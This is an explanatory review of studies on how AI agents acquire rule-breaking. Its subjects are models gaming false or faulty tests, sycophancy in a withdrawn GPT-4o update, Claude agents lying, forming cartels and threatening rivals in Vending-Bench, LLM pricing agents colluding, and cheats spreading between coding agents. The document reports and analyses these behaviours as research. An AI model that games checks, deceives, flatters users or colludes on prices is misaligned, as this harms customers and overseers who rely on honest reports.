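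More capable models still follow bad feedback in other settings. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests in each, so that a correct program would fail them. Six models then revised their programs over eight turns, seeing one failed test at a time. All six ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. GPT-5 often broke a program in response to an altered test and repaired it when it saw a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from turn to turn when all the tests were correct.

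For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the false test made sense. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reward hacking, but it differs from making a tweet nastier to win attention. The models may simply have trusted the test too much, since a failed test is usually good evidence that a program is wrong.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to improve programs using test results. This made them better programmers but also increased the number of harmful edits they made after false tests, from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. Adding false tests to the training data reduced these numbers to 119 and 85. The feedback used to update a model's weights thus affected how strongly it reacted to what it read during a task. The second model became slightly worse on a separate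 set of programming problems, apparently because it had grown more reluctant to act on feedback.

Agents with memory can carry a habit of exploiting loopholes from one task to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games with deliberate loopholes. When agents kept a memory across games, those that had started exploiting a loophole tended to do it again. Harder games led to more exploitation in most cases. Telling agents to obey the rules reduced exploitation but did not end it.

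### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also use an audience's reactions to update a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social-media posts about news stories. Their instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

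The audience consisted of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. For each product, candidate or story, the characters read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. It discards the other message.
- Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts about both messages.

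The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions, with a tie counting as 50%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the original model in brackets.

| Task and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
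| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
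| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, under both training methods. El and Zou call this trade of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". However, some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. For example, the 57.1% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation was an increase from about 9 to 15 of the 1,024 pitches tested. Qwen's win rate in sales rose by only 0.08 percentage points with the same training method.

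Llama's social-media posts are the exception, because they contained less disinformation after training even though they won more contests. A message can therefore please this audience without becoming less accurate. The paper's summary makes the results look neater than they are by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. For elections, it pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

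The harm labels also need careful interpretation. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from its source, and as populism if it used charged phrases such as "take back". One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source reported at least 78. In a sales example, the original model did not mention what a watch case was made of, while the version trained with text feedback made up the claim that it was silicone. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with most of them, but found that GPT-4o had missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

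El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the reward.

A test with people somewhat supported the simulated gains. Participants preferred the sales descriptions that Llama wrote after training with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But their choices were hypothetical, so they lost nothing if a description was false. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrication, which could weaken the effect.

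El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, whatever the audience preferred. They averaged the harm rates over three runs of the detector, which does not show how much the rates would vary if they retrained the models. Perdomo and colleagues described a loop in which a model and its audience adapt to each other, but here the audience never changed, so the experiment shows only how the model adapts.

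### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had flattered real users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A new reward based on user ratings was only one of several changes in the update, which also involved the model's memory and fresher data. OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

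The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same kind of ratings. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the positive results. Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, and agreeable answers could do well at both stages. Agents can also receive approval from other agents, for example through upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

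The return to the old version is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it does not identify which part, because OpenAI reversed all the changes together. The company did not report comparing the same model trained with and without the user ratings. To separate the causes, it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. The case also covers a single update that lasted a few days, so it cannot show whether further rounds of training would have made the model still more sycophantic or whether its sycophancy would have levelled off.

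### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Anthropic came closer to testing a cause when it left out part of a model's training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending-machine businesses and try to make as much money as possible. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in this simulation after Anthropic introduced training meant to make them resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training in business skills. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either.

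Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had. The testers found no cases of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct they had seen before. Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader. It fell for fraudulent suppliers and earned less than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Leaving out the training targeted a suspected cause, so it is a stronger test than withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But it removed both the business training and the training against hostile agents, so it cannot separate their effects. Opus 4.8 may also have differed from its predecessor in other ways. Its poor performance is another possible explanation, since a model that struggles to run a business may also be worse at organising a cartel.

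The behaviour later returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a cheaper competing offer to pressure a supplier, and planning to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The cause is harder to infer from these results because it is unclear whether Anthropic had restored the omitted training.

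The Arena rewards every competitor for making money, yet the models respond differently. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, earned more than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding customers, although it too joined cartels. Models therefore did not need to lie to win, and the profit motive alone does not explain why some lied and others did not.

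## When do pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level?

Some of the models in Vending-Bench Arena formed price cartels. Agents can also keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Researchers have studied it with theory, simulated markets and data from real petrol stations, so pricing is a good case for checking each kind of evidence against the others.

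### Competitive and monopoly prices

At the competitive price, no seller can increase its profit for the day by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit. For the two kettle shops, the competitive price is £16 (£300 a day each) and the monopoly price is £20 (£500 each). An index shows where actual profits fall in this range:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

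If the shops earn £470 each on average, Δ is (470 − 300) / (500 − 300), or 85%. A Δ of 0 means sellers earn no more than they would under competition, and a Δ of 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist would.

Prices can be high for different reasons, and the index does not distinguish between them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) calls high prices collusive only if the agents' policies reward rivals for keeping prices up and punish them for cutting. An agent may instead charge a high price because it has not learned that a lower one would be more profitable. Its owner would probably replace it before long, so high prices caused by this kind of mistake are less of a concern for competition authorities.

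Whether punishment works depends on how much sellers care about the future. Against a rival that copies its price from the day before, a kettle shop that cuts to £16 and stays there earns £540 once and then £300 a day, instead of £500 a day. If the shop counts a pound earned tomorrow as worth δ pounds today, holding the price at £20 is worth more if

500 > 540(1 − δ) + 300δ

which is true when δ is above one sixth. With ten shops, one that undercuts the rest earns £540 on the first day and £60 a day once they have all followed, compared with £100 a day for holding. In that case δ has to be above about 0.92, so collusion takes much more patience when there are more sellers.

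This shows that high prices can last. However, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which outcome a particular learning process will reach.

### How Q-learning sellers reach high prices

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. The products differed slightly, so a small price cut attracted some but not all of the rival's customers. Each agent could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The agents knew nothing about demand at the start and could not communicate.

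Each agent keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, and a column for every price it could charge now. That makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the agent moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards a new value, as in the simpler Q-learning rule for the prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, the new value includes the future as well as the latest payoff:

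profit + δ × highest Q in the next row

The researchers set δ, the weight on the next period, at 0.95. The second term matters most for collusion because it makes the value of a price depend on the situation that the price leads to.

At first, both agents choose prices at random, which fills their tables with rough estimates. Random choices then become rarer. In the most closely studied version, an agent still chooses at random 37% of the time after 250,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million. The rest of the time, it charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Undercutting the rival increases profit immediately, but it also moves both agents to a new row. If the rival tends to charge a low price there, later updates reduce the value of that row and therefore the estimated value of undercutting. Once that estimate drops below the estimated value of holding the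 price, the agent stops undercutting.

The researchers ended a run when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the agents explored. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration, and Δ averaged between 70% and 90% across them.

They then tested what was keeping prices up. In pairs that had finished learning, they forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. For example, when both agents had been charging 1.78 (with costs of 1), the rival cut its price by 13%, to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the undercutting agent's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average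 and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before recovering, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

Agents charged lower prices when they could not use punishment. Those with no memory of past prices charged close to the competitive price. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, the profit gain Δ fell to 16%, and the gaps between the permitted prices could alone produce a Δ of about 12%. These results suggest that the high prices depended on memory and patience, as the theory predicts.

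Changes to the market weakened collusion without ending it. With the same learning settings, Δ fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of this fall occurred because the agents had larger tables and less chance to explore them. With more exploration, Δ was close to 75% for three sellers. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, Δ was 71%. Collusion was disrupted most when a seller entered and left the market at random, which reduced Δ to below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

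### Collusion or incomplete learning?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute this interpretation. They studied a simpler version with only two prices, in which they could work out which pairs of policies involve reward and punishment. Their agents did not systematically learn such policies, and many of the high prices arose without them. They also showed that policies without any punishment scheme can produce the same pattern after a forced price cut, with a fall followed by a recovery. The forced cut is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it first appears.

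Calvano and colleagues had run a second check that does not depend on this pattern. They calculated each agent's best possible policy against its rival's final policy. In the main version of their experiment, both agents were already playing such a policy in about half of the runs, and on average an agent could have gained only 0.2% by switching to one. However, the calculation assumes that the rival has stopped learning, so it does not show how the agents would do against a different kind of competitor.

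The time learning takes is a more serious problem. An agent with a δ of 0.95 gives a profit 100 periods away only 0.6% of the weight of a profit today, so a gain that arrives after hundreds of thousands of periods is worth almost nothing. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. It adds that the sellers have to start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and permitted prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested did better. Firms might need an explicit agreement to arrange this.

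Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the agents learn slowly, but pointed out that profits start to rise well before the agents settle and that firms could train their agents in simulation before using them. To test the value of this training, they split up trained pairs and gave each agent a new partner. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, so the agents had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but this still took thousands of periods.

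Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) present evidence in *Collusion by mistake* that seemingly collusive profits can come from too little exploration, and that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition. Abada and Lambin (2020) reached a similar conclusion for agents that operate batteries in an electricity market. But in Calvano and colleagues' results, Δ tended to be highest when the agents explored extensively and learned slowly, which is hard to explain by a lack of exploration alone. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply to critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish random from mechanical exploration and maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

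Prices can also rise without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai) studies sellers that test different prices while ignoring their competitors. Prices end up competitive if the test results are noisy. If they are clear, the sellers' experiments become correlated, so each seller tends to test a high price while its rival is also charging one, and prices can reach the monopoly level. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a related process, "spontaneous coupling", in which a statistical link between the agents' estimates leads them to coordinate periodically on profitable prices. A regulator looking for threats in these agents' policies could miss why prices are high.

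Many other learning algorithms set competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After 10 million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options that might be very profitable. Two UCB sellers kept their prices close to the maximum. Together, the simulations show that simple learners can keep prices high, and that Q-learners can do so through retaliation, but they don't show that ordinary pricing software will keep prices high within a useful time.

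### Sellers that run on language models

Agents built on language models can reach prices above the competitive level quickly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market designed by Calvano and colleagues. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and they could read recent results and their own short notes (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). They reached such prices within a few dozen periods, without communicating. Their weights did not change, so they adapted entirely in context.

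Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose. The agents' notes suggested they were avoiding price wars, but such notes are weak evidence of what caused their behaviour, because a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language models may draw on textbook accounts of competition in their training data. If so, these agents start with knowledge that a Q-learner has to acquire by trial and error.

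Pricing agents also readily make explicit agreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

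Anthropic counts both outcomes as collusion, but the second is harder to interpret. Sellers of identical goods can also end up charging the same price when they compete, so we would need to know how far the matched price was above the competitive one, and Anthropic's account gives no price levels. The private channel also changes the legal position, because competition law mainly targets explicit agreements.

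Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by language models sold two products, and each firm had lower costs for one of them. Each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, although the firms could not communicate.

The software around a model can determine whether it competes. Bichler and colleagues compared several ways of using language models to set prices, including these two:

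- The model reads the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets one price every period.
- The model reads a summary of its results every 25 periods and gives a probability to each possible price. The software then draws prices from these probabilities until the next update.

When both sellers used the first method, they kept prices high even though the cheapest seller won every customer. When both used the second, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers suggest that agents that see a series of past prices can easily maintain a shared high price, whereas an agent working from summaries shifts towards lower prices whenever a high one fails. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the result. The second method is also much cheaper to run, so some sellers might choose it to save money, regardless of competition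 law.

Owners may also make collusion more stable by trying to improve their agents' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the strategic advice that two sellers shared, using records of their performance. After three rounds, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The advice also worked in markets with different demand. Total profit did not change significantly, so the rewriting made an existing high-price arrangement more regular and balanced, with little evidence that customers paid more.

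### Which differences between sellers break collusion?

Most of these experiments use identical sellers, but real competitors differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time in agents running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They changed an agent's patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, and its information by changing its access to competitors' past prices.

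| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
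| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or in the data they had, as theory predicts. A short-sighted seller has more to gain from undercutting, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. When the sellers used models of different sizes, the final price was almost the same, but they took much longer to reach it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

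Keppo and colleagues report that pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented collusion entirely, because prices never settled. But when the Q-learner kept learning, customers still paid 8% more than the competitive price, about the same as in the market with unequal data.

In the simulated market that Lee used, moving from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. The monopoly price is therefore 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. If Keppo and colleagues' market works similarly, the larger percentage with three sellers than with two does not necessarily mean stronger collusion. With five sellers, the agents did not sustain high prices during the experiment.

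Lee compared models from four providers. Each market had four sellers running inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with each run lasting 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing from their high prices, which drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Because Δ measures profit, it can be low even when prices are very high.

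Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high, whereas Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

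In mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than DeepSeek, which profited the most, and Claude. Only GPT earned less than Gemini. The other sellers could charge slightly less than Gemini and take some of its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners nearly always made undercutting unprofitable, so these language models kept prices high with much weaker punishment. Lee used cheap models with little reasoning, and stronger models might retaliate more or undercut more.

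Lee describes a separate study in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairing models from different providers did not reliably disrupt collusion. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a written prohibition alone did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

Competition authorities therefore cannot assume that every kind of difference between pricing agents weakens collusion. Differences in patience, price data and type of learning algorithm weakened it in these experiments, but a difference in model size did not. The effect of using models from different providers depended on which models competed.

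### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used records of stations' prices to examine whether it reduced competition. The records did not show which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in three aspects of a station's pricing:

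- the number of price changes per day
- the average size of a change
- the time taken to respond to a rival's change.

Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within eight weeks. In a 2020 draft of the study, they identified about 30% of stations as adopters. Most of the changes occurred in mid-2017, soon after the software became widely available. The figures below also come from that draft.

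The study measured each station's margin, which is its price minus the wholesale cost and tax. Margins could rise after adoption because competition had weakened, or because the software predicts demand better or tracks wholesale prices more closely. Better prediction and tracking should also help a station with no competitors in its postcode. If margins rise only at stations that have competitors, a change in competition is therefore the more likely explanation.

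Adopters might also have earned higher margins for other reasons, such as better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, treating it as a sign of a decision at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters can make adoption cheaper for a station, for example by providing training, but its decision should not depend on that one station's manager or local market.

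On average, adoption increased margins by 0.7 cents per litre, or about 9%. Margins rose by 0.8 cents at stations with local competitors, but showed no statistically significant change at stations without them. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 2.2 cents, or about 28%, when both did. These figures imply an original margin of about 8 cents, so the pump price rose by a much smaller percentage. The 2024 article reports the same pattern and adds that margins in markets with three stations rose only when all three had adopted.

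Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned to collude, since software that was simply bad at competing should have raised margins at once. But station owners can give the software other goals or set a minimum price, so the people using it may also have been learning.

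The instrument would also give misleading results if brands that adopted the software changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. Using the quality of local broadband as the instrument instead gave estimates in the same direction but about five times larger, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some stations may have been misclassified as adopters because they were reacting to a rival's software. The researchers think this was uncommon, because in many two-station markets only one station appeared to have adopted.

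Assad and colleagues also could not observe the algorithms. One supplier, a2i Systems, offered its software to several brands, so competing stations may have used similar products. They cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which prices can rise without collusion when firms compete by choosing pricing algorithms. The German data are good evidence that margins rose when competing stations all used the software, but weaker evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

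*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment with known algorithms. People and trained Q-learning agents set prices in the same simple market, where customers bought from the cheapest seller. With two sellers, prices were similar whether a person faced another person or an algorithm, but two algorithms always colluded more than two people. With three sellers, a market with one algorithm was more competitive than an all-human one. When most sellers used algorithms, prices could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. The most successful algorithms had learned to keep a policy that was working and change one that was not, a rule simple enough to use against many opponents.

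### How auction and display rules change the incentives

The rules of a market can make high prices easier or harder to maintain, even if the sellers use the same agents. In auctions where the agents are buyers, they can tacitly collude by keeping bids low. Suppose two agents each value an advertising slot at £10 and can bid any whole number of pounds from £1 to £10, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid £1, each makes an average profit of £4.50.

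In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that raises its bid to £2 makes £8, but one that tries £6 makes only £4, less than before. Only four of the nine higher bids, those from £2 to £5, increase the agent's profit. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other agent's bid, so the agent makes £9 with any of the nine higher bids. An agent that explores at random is therefore more likely to discover in a second-price auction that raising its bid increases its profit.

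The best bid in a first-price auction also depends on what the other agent bids, so the agents have to keep adjusting to each other. In a second-price auction, bidding the full £10 is never worse than any other bid, whatever the other agent does. This should help independent learners reach competitive bids, but it doesn't prevent deliberate collusion. If one agent always bids £10 and the other £1, the first wins for £1 and the second cannot gain by bidding more. Two agents could collude by taking turns to win this way.

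An online marketplace can change the incentives by how it displays sellers. If it showed customers only the cheaper kettle shop, that shop would get all hundred customers instead of ninety and earn £600 for the day. Holding the price at £20 would then be worthwhile only if δ were above one third, instead of one sixth.

That threshold is still low for patient agents, and simulations suggest that rewarding the cheapest seller may not be enough to make prices competitive. When Calvano and colleagues made the two products identical, so that the cheaper seller won all the sales, Δ still exceeded 77%. In work by Bichler and colleagues, language models that read full price histories also kept prices high under this condition.

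A marketplace could instead protect a seller that cuts its price from immediate retaliation. Suppose the first kettle shop to charge £16 kept ninety customers a day for ten days, even after its rival matched the price. It would earn £540 on each of those days instead of only on the first, and the threshold for δ would rise to about 0.84. For agents with a δ of 0.95, like Calvano and colleagues' sellers, the protection would have to last 35 days.

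Keppo and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several such measures, including one by Johnson and colleagues that gives sellers with lower prices a more prominent position. These proposals target Q-learning agents, so they may work differently with language models, which adapt much faster and can follow a high price without reliably punishing price cuts.

Public prices help customers find the cheapest seller, but they also help sellers notice when a rival undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers automatically retrieve the current and past prices of any product. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one seller less access to past prices weakened collusion. A marketplace might weaken collusion somewhat by showing shoppers current prices while limiting sellers' access to detailed price histories, although sellers could still collect the public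 prices themselves.

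## How does rule-breaking spread from one agent to another?

Agents on the same team can often see one another's finished work and whether an automatic check accepted it. If one agent breaks a rule and its work passes the check, its teammates can learn how it broke the rule and that the check didn't stop it. In the experiments below, the agents that pick up the behaviour have fixed weights, so they can pick it up only from what they read.

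### A test that correct code cannot pass

In Vaid's programming problems, the faulty test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from changing or bypassing the tests, or from writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

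In teams, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis for each experiment in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The rest ran on four other OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5.

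Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of exposure, because Vaid did not choose which agents saw a cheat. Agents saw only honest work if nobody on their team had cheated in the previous round, which is more likely on problems where agents are less inclined to cheat anyway.

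Later experiments avoided this weakness by planting accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat still had a large effect, but gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from a baseline of 44% instead of 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, with or without an example to copy.

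### Permission and method

An accepted cheat could spread because other agents see that the system tolerates cheating, which Vaid calls "permission", or because they see a way to cheat that works, which Vaid calls "method". The experiments with gpt-5.6-luna varied the two separately.

| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No record, but a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
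| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat labelled as accepted, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat and the sentence, without labels | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat, the label and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

These figures come from three experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Besides the sentence, the first two rows differ in that the agents with an empty record were in teams and the others worked alone. But removing the sentence also reduced the number of agents that cheated within teams, from 81 to 68.

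Both explanations have support. The sentence about acceptance contained no method, yet many agents that read it cheated. An unlabelled cheat carried no sign of official approval, and most agents that saw one also cheated. However, an unlabelled cheat shows both a method and a teammate's willingness to break the rule. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it appeared under a teammate's name.

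The clearest evidence that agents copy a cheat because it seems permitted comes from changing only its label. The odds of copying a cheat were about 22 times higher when the record showed it as accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later overturned. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents picked up the idea of the cheat rather than the code itself.

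Some agents may also have taken an accepted program's strange answer as a sign that the problem called for that answer, much as false tests led Chen and colleagues' models to reinterpret a problem. When Vaid added a plain note to the record that the test was faulty and its expected answer was wrong, the share of agents passing the test fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

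News about consequences can change agents' behaviour even when they already know how to break the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but these charged nearly twice as much as the others. With a small fine and a low chance of an audit, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8% of trials. When its instructions also mentioned that another company had been fined, the figure rose to 92%. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 12% to 80%.

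News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, and the fall in compliance was statistically significant for only two of the twelve models. These models may have been updating their estimate of the risk rather than following a group's example.

### When a cheat dies out

Honest solutions can displace a cheat if enough of them pass the same check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models until they cheated on a flawed automatic check. They then gave other models three to ten of these agents' programs as examples for new tasks. All the examples had passed the check, some by cheating.

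The researchers derived a condition for whether a rare cheat spreads as each agent's passing work becomes the next agent's examples. Let k be the number of examples an agent reads, θ the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u its chance of passing when none is. If a small share x of all examples are cheats, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx. It then produces a passing cheat with a probability of about kxθ, while honest work passes with a probability of about u. The share of cheats in the next set of examples is therefore about Rx, where

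R = kθ/u

R is the factor by which the share of cheats changes at each step, so cheating fades if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. For example, if an agent reads five examples, one of which is a cheat, it might copy the cheat 6% of the time. If it can solve 60% of tasks honestly, R is 0.5 and the share of cheats halves at each step. On harder tasks, where it can solve only 20% honestly, R is 1.5 and the share grows by half at each step. The calculation assumes that no agent cheats without seeing an example, which was not true of Vaid's teams.

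Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in chains of agents. Across all tasks, honest work generally reduced the share of cheats, but on hard tasks, several chains kept cheating after the trained agent had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

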